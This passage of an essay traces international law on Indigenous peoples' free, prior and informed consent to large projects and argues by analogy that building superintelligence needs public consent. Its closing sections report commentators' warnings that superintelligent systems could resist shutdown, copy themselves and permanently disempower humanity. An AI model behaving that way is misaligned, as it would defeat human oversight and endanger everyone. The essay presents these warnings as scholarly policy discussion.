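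Anaya allowed two exceptions. The state may proceed without consent if it can establish conclusively that the project will not substantially affect any of the people's rights over their land and resources, a situation he considered "mostly a theoretical possibility". It may also proceed if the project restricts those rights no more than human rights law permits. The state must then show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a valid public purpose, and an impartial court should be able to review the decision. Neither raising revenue nor making private profit counts as a valid purpose. These conditions clarify how a government could overturn the presumption, which Anaya had left unclear in 2009.

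He also considered the many peoples who refuse even to enter consultations because they fear being pushed into accepting a mine they don't want. Anaya held that if a people clearly opposes a project and declines to talk, the state has met its duty to consult. It must also accept that the people have withheld their consent, and it may not keep pressing them to negotiate. In his view, consent serves its purpose only if the terms are just and protect the people's rights, so a government cannot use a signed agreement to justify unfair terms.

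Anaya's general rule is a bold reading of existing law. He listed the Saramaka judgment among his authorities, but the Court had refused to treat the right to property as a bar to every concession, and states had removed a similar rule from Article 32 during negotiations. The rule is easier to defend on practical grounds. If nearly every mine or oil field on Indigenous land damages something the people depend on, a test based on the project's size adds little protection and gives companies one more thing to dispute.

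### What kind of thing consent is

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a panel that writes studies for the Human Rights Council, approaches consent through human rights, as Anaya did, in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). The study ends with the panel's formal advice on consent. In earlier advice, which Barelli quotes, the panel held that states should obtain consent in matters of "fundamental importance" for a people's rights, survival, dignity and well-being.

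That earlier advice keeps a threshold but bases it on importance instead of size. Judging importance means considering the people's own perspective and priorities as well as the likely impact. An engineer can measure a reservoir without speaking to anyone in the valley, but has to ask the people there what the valley means to them. Besides industrial projects, the panel named the creation of natural parks and game reserves among the measures with a substantial impact. These may involve no construction but can still shut people out of their land.

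Experts still debate whether consent is legally a right, a principle or a safeguard, according to the United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023). If it is a right, a government that approves a mine over a people's refusal wrongs them even if the mine turns out to be harmless. If it is a safeguard, as Anaya thought, the government can reply that the rights consent protects were not harmed, or that strict monitoring would have protected them just as well. If it is a principle, it might guide the government's decision without settling it.

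### Tauli-Corpuz and the burden of proof

Victoria Tauli-Corpuz, who followed Anaya as rapporteur in 2014, described consultation and consent both as safeguards for other rights and as an extension of self-determination in *Mandate impacts in favour of the protection of the rights of indigenous* (2020). If self-determination is the deeper basis, no amount of monitoring can satisfy a people's interest in deciding for itself.

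She treated consent as an obligation when a measure would have a significant impact on Indigenous peoples' rights. She kept a threshold, which Anaya had given up for extraction within a territory, but did not refer to scale. Her threshold also looks lower than the Court's, since an impact can be significant without being "major" or "profound".

Like the Court in Saramaka, she treated consultation as a continuing exchange. She also wrote that an extractive project may need consent at several stages, from the first impact studies through exploration and production to site closure. Villagers who let a company drill test holes have not agreed to a mine. This protects them because a project's effects are least certain when they first have to decide.

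Tauli-Corpuz found that the dispute over the veto continued. Indigenous peoples held that governments must respect their will, while governments and companies called that a veto and rejected it from the outset. Like Anaya, she wanted to move the debate beyond the word "veto", and she proposed to do so by focusing on the burden of proof. Under her proposal, a government that goes ahead without consent must show that its decision is lawful, necessary and proportionate to a valid public purpose. A court or another impartial body must be able to review this and check that the project does not affect the people's physical and cultural survival. If the government fails on any of these points, it should not proceed without consent.

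This is more useful than further argument about vetoes because it gives a judge something to decide, though it doesn't end the disagreement. The government may override the people's refusal only if it proves its case, so the people have a right to refuse that a judge can set aside. How well that right protects them depends on how readily judges believe governments that claim to act in the public interest. Stavenhagen's account of the Narmada shows how freely officials make that claim.

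UN experts' advice can have effects even though it binds no government. In Honduras, Tauli-Corpuz took up the case of Berta Cáceres, an Indigenous leader whom gunmen killed in 2016 after she opposed the Agua Zarca dam. Tauli-Corpuz and other UN experts pressed the government and wrote to the dam's financial backers. Several investors, including the Dutch development bank FMO, later suspended their funding.

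### How the Court and the rapporteurs differ

| Source | What triggers consent | How firm the duty is | What exceptions remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stavenhagen, 2003 | A major development project, and in one passage any project affecting an Indigenous area | A recommendation, though he called consent "essential" | None stated |
| Inter-American Court, 2007 | A large-scale project with a major impact on the people's territory | A legal duty to obtain consent | None stated |
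| Anaya, 2009 | A significant, direct impact; relocation; hazardous waste | A strong presumption, which becomes a prohibition for relocation and waste | Unspecified reasons can overturn the presumption |
| Anaya, 2012 | A significant impact on rights essential to survival | A requirement, and a presumption for all extraction on the people's land | Where consent is not strictly required, limits on rights must still be necessary and proportionate |
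| Anaya, 2013 | Any extractive project within the territory | A general rule, with the burden of proof on the state | No substantial effect on rights, or a necessary and proportionate limit for a valid public purpose |
| Tauli-Corpuz, 2020 | A significant impact on the people's rights | An obligation, with the burden of proof on the state | A lawful, necessary and proportionate limit that leaves the people's survival intact |

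The later rapporteurs ask for consent more often than the Court does, but they also let governments override a refusal in some cases. For a small gold mine on land to which a people already holds title, the government probably needs only to consult them under the Saramaka rule, but it needs their consent under Anaya's 2013 rule. A huge mine on the same land might be the only known source of a mineral essential to hospitals. The Court required consent for projects on this scale and mentioned no exception. Anaya and Tauli-Corpuz would let the government try to prove that the mine is necessary and proportionate, and here it might succeed.

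The exception may apply more widely than Anaya and Tauli-Corpuz intended. Anaya took it from Article 46 of the Declaration, which permits strictly necessary limits on the rights it sets out. Article 10, which bans relocation without consent, is part of the same Declaration, so a government's lawyers could argue that such relocation is sometimes lawful. That would undo the clearest prohibition in Anaya's 2009 report. The better reply is that a general clause on limits should not override a specific ban, but neither Anaya nor Tauli-Corpuz addressed the point in their discussions of these limits.

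Whether superintelligence would need consent depends on which of these triggers one borrows. An argument based on size alone can draw on the Court's phrase "large-scale" and on Stavenhagen's title, but the later reports support it less. On Tauli-Corpuz's account, the need for consent depends on which rights the technology threatens, whose they are and how seriously it threatens them, so a very large project that endangered nobody's rights would not need consent.

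The broad agreement that serious impacts call for consent is also less impressive than the number of documents suggests, because their authors relied on one another. The Court quoted Stavenhagen in 2007, and Anaya then quoted the Court. In 2015 the Court cited Tauli-Corpuz's expert testimony in a case about two other peoples in Suriname, the Kaliña and the Lokono. Barelli observes that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights drew its reasoning almost entirely from the Inter-American cases when it ruled in 2010 that Kenya should have obtained the Endorois people's consent before turning their land into a game reserve. The decisions that repeat the Court's brief reasoning in Saramaka offer little independent argument to a government that rejects it.

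The UN Human Rights Committee offers better support, because it interprets a different treaty, the covenant on civil and political rights, and has decided its own cases on minority cultures. In *Poma v. Peru* (2009), which Anaya cites, the committee required consent for measures that "substantially compromise or interfere with" economic activities important to a community's culture. Its test, like those of the later rapporteurs, depends on what the people would lose and does not mention the project's scale.

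## What counts as a large project, and who decides

A rule that requires consent for projects above a certain size needs a way to measure size, and the Inter-American Court did not supply one. The measure could be the project's physical size, the severity of the harm, or the share of territory or number of people affected. It could also be how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, how they add to the effects of nearby projects, or whether the affected people can survive as a people.

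UN guidance uses several of these measures for a different purpose. According to Barelli, the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, a UN advisory body, holds that a people can give informed consent only if it knows a project's nature, size, pace, reversibility, scope and duration. So a people whose consent the state seeks should learn whether the damage will be permanent. But the Court did not tell states to consider permanence when they decide whether they need that consent.

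### Three projects on eight measures

In a hypothetical case, a people of 8,000 holds title to 200,000 hectares of forest. An oil company wants to drill a test well, which means clearing 60 hectares for a road and drilling site and working there for four months. If it strikes oil, it plans to add forty more wells and a pipeline. A second company wants to dig a five-hectare gold mine on the hill where the people bury their dead and hold their most important rites. The government wants to build a dam that would flood half the territory and force 3,000 people to move.

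| Measure | Test well | Mine on the sacred hill | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical size | 60 hectares | 5 hectares | 100,000 hectares |
| Severity | Low, unless the well leaks | Very high for religious life, low for food | Very high for homes, food and religious life |
| Share of the territory | 0.03 per cent | 0.0025 per cent | 50 per cent |
| People affected | About 400, who hunt there | All 8,000 | All 8,000, of whom 3,000 lose their homes |
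| Duration | Four months of work, then decades of regrowth | Ten years of work and a permanent loss | As long as the dam stands |
| Reversibility | Mostly reversible | Irreversible | Partly reversible, if someone removes the dam |
| Cumulative effect | High, because forty wells may follow | Low | Medium, because new roads may bring settlers |
| Threat to survival as a people | None from this well alone | Uncertain | High |

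The dam is the largest project by area, followed by the well and then the mine. The mine is the worst by reversibility, because nobody can restore the hill. The test well is the most serious by cumulative effect, because it may be the first of forty-one. The dam ranks high on almost every measure, so any sensible test will count it as large, but whether the mine and the well count depends heavily on the measure chosen.

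Under the Saramaka judgment, the government needs consent for the dam, and the survival limit may forbid the dam altogether. The test well needs only consultation, a share of the benefits and an independent impact assessment. The mine occupies one forty-thousandth of the territory, so it is not large-scale, and the consent rule does not seem to cover it. But if a court finds that the people could not continue as a people without the hill, the survival limit prohibits the mine whatever its size. Otherwise, the government only has to consult them about it. The people themselves do not have the final say in either case, which is odd because the mine is the project whose harm they understand best.

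Anaya's tests handle the case of the mine better. His 2009 scale creates a strong presumption against it, because destroying the hill would significantly and directly affect the people's lives. His 2012 test requires consent if the rites are essential to their survival as a distinct people. The dam needs consent under any version of his views because it would relocate people.

In 2009 Anaya would probably have treated consent to the test well as only the aim of the talks. But his 2013 rule covers all extraction within the territory, and he rejected the common claim by companies and governments that exploration is exempt. He argued that exploration can also affect rights, and that starting it without asking creates distrust that makes any later agreement harder. The government could still try to prove conclusively that the well would not substantially affect the people's rights. It would have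 a better chance than most because the site is small and the work would take four months, though the forty wells that might follow would weaken its case.

Share of territory is the easiest of these measures to apply, since anyone can read it off a map, but it is a poor guide to what a people stands to lose. Physical size is no use for some decisions. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples' Rights* applies consultation and consent to laws and administrative acts as well as to projects. A law abolishing communal ownership takes up no land but could do more damage than the dam.

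### Decisions that measured the loss

The UN Human Rights Committee has looked mainly at the effect on a people's way of life. In *Länsman v. Finland*, the 1994 case that the Saramaka judgment cites, Finland's forestry board had allowed a company to quarry stone where Sami herders kept reindeer. The committee found no violation of the herders' right to their culture, because officials had consulted them and the quarrying so far had only a limited impact. Barelli thinks it plausible that the committee would have asked for more than consultation if the impact had been greater.

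The UN Human Rights Committee got such a case fifteen years later. Ángela Poma Poma, who belonged to an Aymara herding community in the Peruvian highlands, complained that the government had drilled wells that drained the groundwater her people depended on for their livelihood. The committee found against Peru in *Views of the Human Rights Committee under Article 5, Paragraph 4* (2009), adopted on 27 March. *Consenting to Dispossession* (2018) notes that the committee took into account that Peru had never consulted her or her community about the wells.

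A well takes up very little ground but can dry out pasture far beyond the site. If the test had been physical size, Peru could have argued that it needed only to consult the herders. The committee's test depended instead on the loss of their livelihood. But Peru had done nothing to consult them, so it would have lost even if consultation were all it owed. The committee therefore stated a consent rule that it didn't need to decide the case, much as the Inter-American Court had done in Saramaka.

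In the 1970s, Kenya turned the Endorois people's land around Lake Bogoria into a game reserve and began to evict them. The reserve would preserve the land, but the Endorois lost their homes and pasture. In *Endorois v. Kenya* (2010), the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the African human rights charter, found that Kenya should have obtained their consent first and that its failure to do so was part of the violation.

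The Commission borrowed the Saramaka rule, but the passage that Barelli quotes omits the words "large-scale" and requires consent for "any development or investment projects that would have a major impact". If the omission was deliberate, the African rule would cover the small mine on the sacred hill. It may have been an accident, since the Commission otherwise followed the Inter-American cases closely. The decision is also unclear about whether states must obtain consent or only seek it. In discussing property, the Commission wrote that consent must be "accorded", and then faulted Kenya for failing to "seek" it.

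In a non-binding general comment, another UN committee, on economic, social and cultural rights, has asked for consent when a people's cultural resources are at risk, especially those tied to their way of life. By that standard, the mine on the hill needs consent and the test well probably does not.

### The Inter-American cases after Saramaka

*Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012) concerned oil exploration on the land of the Sarayaku, a Kichwa people of the Amazon. According to Vlahušić (2020), in *The Duty to Consult in Case Sarayaku v. Ecuador*, Ecuador signed a contract in 1996 with the Argentine oil company CGC, covering an area called Block 23. The Sarayaku held about 65 per cent of that area. Ecuador had recognised their title in 1992 but kept the subsoil, and it did not consult them about the contract. CGC offered them money, jobs and medical care, which they turned down.

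In 2002 the company began a seismic survey under the protection of soldiers, using underground explosions to locate oil. It set up seven heliports, felled trees that the Sarayaku used for food, and destroyed caves and sources of drinking water. It also left about 1,400 kilograms of high explosive scattered across the block, some of it buried. The Sarayaku had to suspend some ceremonies and could no longer move freely through their forest. All this happened in the contract's first phase, before the planned twenty years of extraction.

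The Court held that Ecuador had violated the Sarayaku's rights to communal property and cultural identity by failing to consult them. Ecuador argued that it had signed the contract before it ratified Convention 169. The Court replied that the Convention still applied to later decisions and effects, so the duty existed from at least May 1999, three years before the survey began. It also called the duty to consult a general principle of international law, which would bind states that have never ratified the Convention.

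As Vlahušić observes, the judges did not address consent. They could have decided whether a survey that leaves explosives in a people's forest has a major impact, and so whether exploration can ever require consent. But Ecuador had not consulted the people at all, which gave the judges a reason to decide the case without answering those questions.

In *Case of the Kaliña and Lokono Peoples v. Suriname* (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights again ruled on the lack of consultation without deciding whether the project was large enough to need consent. The case concerned eight communities on the lower Marowijne River, where a company had mined bauxite in a nature reserve on the peoples' traditional land. Suriname had granted the concession decades earlier, but the Court held that it should have consulted the communities before mining began in 1997.

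The Court returned to consent in 2024, in a case about a planned shipping canal across Nicaragua. The route crossed the land of the Rama and Kriol peoples, and the Court found that the government had not obtained their free and informed consent. The case showed that the Court still applied the consent rule, but not how large a project must be to trigger it, since a canal between two oceans is large by any measure.

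### Lists in Colombia, a spectrum in Canada

Colombia's Constitutional Court adopted the Saramaka rule within two years. In 2009, in judgment T-769, it suspended the Mandé Norte copper and gold project, which affected Embera and Afro-Colombian communities. It held that the state must obtain the communities' consent for large-scale projects with a major impact on their territory.

The court made the rule more precise in 2011 with Judgment T-129, which requires consent when a measure would relocate a community, store or dump toxic waste on its land, or have such a high social, cultural and environmental impact that it endangered the community's existence. The court confirmed this list in 2018, in a ruling meant to unify its case law. The first two items come from the UN Declaration and are easy to check, since a government knows whether it plans to move people or to store or dump waste. Only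 the third requires estimating the size of the impact, and its threshold is high. The mine on the sacred hill would need consent only if losing the hill threatened the people's existence.

In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), a case about logging on islands that the Haida claimed, Canada's Supreme Court held that how deeply the government must consult a people depends on the strength of their claim to the land and the seriousness of the harm. If the claim is weak and the harm minor, the government may need only to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. A strong claim and a risk of damage that money cannot repair call for deep consultation, which can include giving the people a formal part in the decision and written reasons for it. But the court said that a people has no veto while its claim remains unproven.

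Once a people has proved its title to land, governments and companies need its consent to use that land. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the court recognised the Tsilhqot'in people's title to about 1,750 square kilometres. A government can still override a refusal, but it must show that it consulted properly, that it has a compelling public purpose, and that the intrusion is proportionate. It also may not deprive future generations of the benefit of the land, a condition that resembles the survival limit in *Saramaka*.

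The Canadian approach can therefore reverse the order of the three projects. On proven title land, even the test well needs consent or a justification that would satisfy a court. On land where a people claims title but has not yet proved it, the dam may go ahead after deep consultation. This approach considers ownership, which most of the other tests do not, but it disadvantages peoples who cannot afford decades of litigation. The court reduced this disadvantage a little in *Tsilhqot'in* by warning that a government which builds without consent may have to cancel the project if the people later prove their title.

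In February 2025 a judge of Canada's Federal Court considered a planned disposal site for radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario. The Kebaowek First Nation opposed the site, relying on the UN Declaration's article on hazardous waste. The judge ordered further consultation because the nuclear regulator had refused to take the Declaration into account. She also held that free, prior and informed consent requires a more thorough process aimed at agreement, but does not give a veto. On her reading, even the hazardous waste article, one of the two places where the Declaration most plainly requires consent, requires only a stronger form of consultation. The company that runs the site appealed.

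### How a large project becomes a small one

Most of these tests depend on an adjective, such as "major", "significant" or "substantial". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights added to the ambiguity when it summed up its Saramaka judgment, allowing concessions only if the state ensures that they "do not significantly affect" the people's traditional lands. Taken literally, that would forbid every project large enough to need consent, so the consent rule would never apply. The Court's order requires Suriname only to "minimize the damaging effects", which is probably closer to what the judges meant.

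A government that wants to avoid asking for consent can exploit this vagueness by calling the project small, or it can define the people's land narrowly. Suriname's 1992 forestry law promised to respect customary rights only in villages, settlements and farm plots, and only "as much as possible". On a map showing just those places, a logging concession that avoided them would appear to harm nobody. The Saramaka worked with the anthropologist Richard Price to make a different map, marking hundreds of places where they find the trees they use for boats, roofs and cooking oil. The effects of the same concession would look much larger on that map. Anaya had met other governments that consulted about dams and mines only when their own law recognised the land as Indigenous, and he rejected the practice.

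Companies also influence how a project's effects are measured. CGC hired the firm that carried out the first environmental study for Block 23, and the ministry approved the study in 1997. Ecuador later presented the study, along with the company's efforts to win over the Sarayaku, as a kind of consultation. The Court rejected this because a state may not delegate its duty to consult to a third party, especially the company that wants to extract the oil.

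The most common remedy, which the Saramaka judgment requires, is an independent assessment before the government grants anything. In its 2008 interpretation of the judgment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights pointed to the Akwé: Kon Guidelines, an international standard for studying the cultural, environmental and social effects of projects on Indigenous land and sacred sites. Anaya would either keep project promoters out of the assessment or subject their work to independent review, with the people taking part. He also wanted the people to see the project's financial details, in confidence if necessary. He held that a company without the people's consent must also make its own independent check of whether the project meets international standards, and abandon the project if it does not, even if the government has issued a permit.

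These measures would help, but even an independent expert may discount what the people say. *Silencing consultation and indigenous descriptions of the world*, an article about consultation in impact assessment, argues that how the Inter-American Court and Commission interpret Indigenous testimony could undermine its use as evidence of environmental harm. If assessors treat a villager's account of a dying river as a statement about her culture, they may not count it as evidence about the river.

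Someone must also decide whether the measured impact is enough to require consent. *L'effacement du droit au consentement préalable, libre et éclairé des peuples autochtones* (Farget, 2019), a study of how Inter-American judges have treated consent, cites Dominique Leydet's objection that if a right depends on the extent of the impact, a third party, such as an official or a judge, must determine that extent. This reproduces the unequal relationship that consent was supposed to correct, and it bypasses the Indigenous people's own criteria for what they can accept.

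The objection is weaker when a judge decides than when an official does, but courts are slow. The Inter-American Court ruled on Block 23 sixteen years after Ecuador signed the contract for it. One could instead let the people classify the project and require the government to go to court if it disagrees. A people opposed to a road would then have a reason to call it a major project, just as the ministry has a reason to call it a minor one. But the government should still be the one that has to go to court, because wrongly treating a road as minor may destroy a burial ground, which is worse than the delay caused by wrongly treating it as major.

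### Splitting projects and learning too late

Even an honest assessor can miss a large project if it is proposed in pieces. A ministry that wants the dam could first license an access road, then a quarry for the concrete, then a low dam that floods a single valley, and years later a higher wall. Each step might fall below the threshold. By the last one, much of the harm has happened, and the ministry can cite the money already spent as a reason to finish.

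*Länsman* illustrates the difficulty, though Finland did not act in bad faith. The committee judged the quarrying done so far, which was limited. If a quarry grows a little each year, each expansion looks small compared with the existing quarry, but the herders have to live with the whole of it.

The Court's 2008 instruction to assess cumulative effects was for applying the survival limit, not for deciding when a state needs consent. Barelli goes further and reports that a state needs consent whenever several small projects together resemble a large one. This extension is sensible because without it, a government could add up the effects of ten concessions, conclude that the people will survive them, and claim that it only needs to consult about each one.

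A better safeguard might be to involve the people affected before the work is divided into separate projects. Anaya wanted Indigenous peoples to take part in the strategic plans in which governments decide where to look for oil or minerals. All forty-one wells would appear in such a plan before the first was drilled. He found only a few countries that did this. Some governments awarded exploration licences through bidding before anyone had consulted the people living there.

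Often, though, nobody knows a project's full effects in advance. In a passage that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights quoted, Stavenhagen wrote that large projects bring social and economic changes "frequently not well understood, much less foreseen" by the authorities promoting them. People who consent to such a project are relying on a forecast, and they suffer most of the harm if it is wrong.

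Anaya, like Tauli-Corpuz after him, wanted governments to seek consent again at each stage of a project. He also described agreements under which companies and Indigenous peoples jointly monitor the effects. Staged consent and monitoring suit the oil field, because the people can permit one well, see what it does to the creek and refuse the other forty. They help much less with the dam or the mine, because later consent can change very little once the reservoir has filled or the hill has gone. A project that cannot be undone therefore needs a stricter decision at the start, which is a good reason to give reversibility more weight than the size-based tests do.

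The Inter-American Court has moved some way towards this. In a judgment made public in March 2025, it considered oil projects near the Tagaeri and Taromenane, peoples of the Ecuadorian Amazon who avoid contact with outsiders. Officials cannot consult them without breaking their isolation, and contact could expose them to fatal diseases. The Court held that Ecuador has a precautionary duty to protect them from serious or irreversible harm, even when scientists have not established what a project will do.

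### Whether consent has shrunk back into consultation

Some critics think judges have quietly retreated from consent since Saramaka. Farget argues that in the Inter-American system the right to consent has gradually become confused with the duty to consult and has begun to disappear. She also sees signs that the right weakened between Stavenhagen's reports and Anaya's, but says this needs more research.

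The Court's orders give her some support. In 2007 it told Suriname to recognise the Saramaka's right to give or withhold consent where necessary. In 2012 it told Ecuador to *consult* the Sarayaku about future projects. Both states had lost on consultation, so that doesn't easily explain the difference.

Her charge fits the Sarayaku judgment better than the law as a whole. The African Commission found a violation because consent was missing, Colombia's court adopted a list of cases that require consent, and the Inter-American Court returned to requiring it in the Nicaraguan canal case, five years after she wrote. When she compares Anaya with Stavenhagen, she does not discuss Anaya's later reports, which call for consent more often than his 2009 report did.

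Judges might retreat because the Court depends on the cooperation of the states it rules against. Farget quotes Monica Yriart, who writes that most state authorities in the Inter-American system, in countries such as Colombia, Argentina and Peru, openly oppose Saramaka. According to Yriart, disagreement over consent also long delayed the American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the Organization of American States adopted only in 2016.

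Defenders of the sliding scale can reply that states would not have accepted any consent requirement without it. States had refused the 1993 draft of the UN Declaration, which required consent for every project on Indigenous land, and they approved a more flexible text by 143 votes to 4. Suriname voted for it. According to a UN press release, Suriname's representative referred to Article 32 and said that the level of consultation depended on the circumstances. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited that press release against Suriname two months later. Suriname probably would not have voted for the text if it had believed it was agreeing to a veto over every logging road.

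But this history supports a flexible rule more than a threshold based on size. Article 32 has no separate standard for large projects, and the Court announced one only after the vote on the Declaration. If Yriart is right, authorities in several states have openly opposed the judgment that introduced it. The states that voted for the Declaration did accept a text requiring consent for relocation and hazardous waste whatever the project's size, so a government would find it much harder to avoid those requirements by calling a project small.

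## The argument from large projects to superintelligence

The argument that superintelligence would need the strongest consent has four premises:

1. The law requires stronger agreement as a project's impact grows, up to consent.
2. The reason for this is not peculiar to Indigenous and tribal peoples.
3. Superintelligence would affect people more than any project the rule has governed.
4. An impact beyond the top of the scale requires at least what the top requires.

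The conclusion is that nobody may build superintelligence without the strongest consent of the people it would affect.

The rulings and reports on Indigenous peoples support the first premise, although the later rapporteurs measure a project's impact by the rights it threatens rather than by its size. The argument also raises two moral questions: whether the reasons for the rule apply beyond these peoples, and whether any requirement could sensibly be stricter than their right to refuse. The claim that superintelligence would have a greater impact than any dam or mine is empirical.

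The argument also works only if "impact" means the same thing throughout. In *Saramaka* it means the effect on one people's territory and way of life. A technology could change the world economy more than any dam has and still affect each community less than a reservoir affects a village it floods.

### Who has argued for something like it

The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) came close to this argument in an essay for the news site Vox. She applied the Roman proverb "What touches all should be decided by all" to superintelligent AI. The proverb is better known with "approved" instead of "decided". That version is stricter, because a person can take part in a decision and still lose the vote.

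Samuel also rejected the claim that people have consented to AI by using it. She said that many users know little about its downsides, and that some use a technology only because they would fall behind at work without it. These objections match two of the conditions in FPIC, that consent be informed and free. She added that agreeing to use a chatbot is not agreeing to the building of AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning a general-purpose reasoning machine that surpasses humans. Tauli-Corpuz similarly wanted separate consent for exploring a site and for mining it.

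Samuel's precedents are less convincing. She cited the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as cases where people sought democratic input into a technology that could wipe out humanity. But governments negotiated those treaties, and several had already built nuclear weapons without asking anyone. The treaties show that states can restrict a dangerous technology, not that everyone affected by one has ever approved it.

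The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagined a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a one per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström wrote that the driver at least asks, while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström wanted collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He didn't want to give each person a veto, because that would in effect ban every project that affects many people.

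Some of the people behind the 2025 Statement also speak of consent. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that he had signed a call for prohibition until there is "widespread public consent", a stronger phrase than the Statement's "buy-in". In the launch release, Hardin complained that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the same release, asked only that the public have "a much stronger say", which consultation might satisfy. Aguirre said that the institute had asked humanity and that people found the race unacceptable. But according to SiliconANGLE (2025), it had polled 2,000 American adults, and a poll can show that people object without giving them the power to refuse.

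Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) calls it tyranny to build superintelligence "without the permission or consent of the people". It also asks for "a voice" and a seat at the table, which people can have without being able to stop anything.

Stuart Russell told AFP in February 2026 that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is a dereliction of duty by governments (Fortune, 2026). The companies impose this risk on people who never agreed to it. But a government's duty to protect its citizens doesn't depend on whether they have consented, so someone who shares Russell's view could want the companies stopped even if most people accepted the risk.

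OpenAI once accepted part of the argument. Its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should democratically decide on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, and admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. In passages quoted in a forum post, *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, they also proposed leaving weaker systems largely alone and reserving strict rules for those with "power beyond any technology yet created". That comes close to conceding that requirements should rise with impact and that superintelligence would have the greatest impact. But the company would still decide whether to build the systems, even if the public decided how they behave.

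Samuel, Häggström, Browne and the Truthdig essayist all appeal to consent in general, and none of them cites FPIC or the Saramaka judgment. Häggström starts from the informed consent that doctors seek from patients, while Samuel and the Truthdig essayist appeal mainly to democracy. The law on large projects would give them an existing rule under which a greater impact leads to a right to refuse. They would then have to show that superintelligence belongs at the top of that scale of impact.

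### Severity, reach, duration and reversibility

The largest projects under the consent rule have displaced thousands of people or threatened to split a territory in two. How superintelligence compares with these projects depends on whether people could control it.

Häggström expects that even if they could, it would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform all aspects of society. It would affect far more people than any dam, and the change would probably be permanent, although governments could soften it with taxes, benefits and new laws. It is less clear how severe the harm to each person would be. A translator in Lisbon who loses her job suffers a real harm, but she keeps her home, her neighbours and her language. A Saramaka family whose village was flooded by a reservoir may lose far more.

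The effects look more severe if survival means the ability to keep a way of life, as the Court said in 2008. In a 2026 article quoted by Truthdig, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the technology could let people "radically modify human biology". Many people might welcome such changes, but others might feel that living among redesigned humans had ended their way of life, even though nobody had died.

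Now suppose people could not control a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that mass unemployment, new biological weapons, wars and police states could all be catastrophic, but that humanity would probably survive them. They consider an AI system capable of permanently disempowering humanity worse, because nobody could recover from it and extinction would plausibly follow.

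Such a loss would be hard to reverse. Engineers can take down a dam, even if the valley never fully recovers, but Browne expects superintelligent systems to be able to improve themselves, copy themselves and resist being shut down. He compares them with nuclear weapons, which can do none of these things.

If people lose control of superintelligence, it exceeds every project in the case law on all four measures. If they keep control, it clearly exceeds those projects only in reach, though it probably does in duration too. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely people are to lose control.

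### What experts and company leaders estimate

Nobody can calculate the probability of losing control the way an engineer might estimate the chance that a dam will burst, because there is no record of similar systems. The best-known evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences. When asked to assume that someone develops AI that can outperform humans on all tasks, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

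Extinction is only an example in that question, so a researcher who feared a permanent world dictatorship could have given the same answer as one who feared that everybody would die. According to The New Atlantis, a 2022 survey instead asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. This wording specifies loss of control as the cause, but it still combines extinction with an outcome that people might survive.

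The 2023 result shows that serious worry is common among people who know the technology, though most respondents put the chance below 10 per cent. It doesn't show that the worried minority is right, since being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world. The answers also predate three years of rapid progress.

Company leaders have given similar figures, which others sometimes repeat carelessly. Truthdig's 2026 essay reports that Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance that his technology might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues quote him as giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a range that Häggström traces to a 2023 interview. The essay cites only the top of that range and describes a civilisational catastrophe as the death of everyone.

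Truthdig also reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of everyone dying at 20 per cent, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Altman has avoided giving a number. The New Atlantis reports that when an interviewer asked him whether he would push a button to stop AI if it had a five per cent chance of ending the world, he said he would push one to slow it down. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 letter on extinction risk, according to the Center for AI Safety. Browne wrote in 2026 that company heads now prefer to obscure the issue, hoping to avoid regulation, but he gave no examples.

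An executive who warns that his product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is, so there is less reason to trust these statements as admissions against the speakers' own interest. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* traces how companies revived the idea of AGI in the 2010s and cites the view that the term became "central to their marketing efforts".

### Doubts about superintelligence

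Some critics think the prospect of superintelligence owes more to politics than to science. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. According to excerpts in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, O'Sullivan calls the prospect a "quasi-political forecast" that has little to do with scientific consensus, and notes that the people predicting it most loudly are the ones building the systems.

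O'Sullivan has a point about motives, but a forecast can be self-serving and still be correct. Not all the warnings come from people with something to sell, either. Scher and his colleagues work for a non-profit that wants development halted, and Bengio and Hinton have both called for a prohibition.

His political argument may even support the case for consent. He writes that when people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and let a small group of technologists determine their future. Someone who rejects every forecast of extinction could still want to return that decision to the public.

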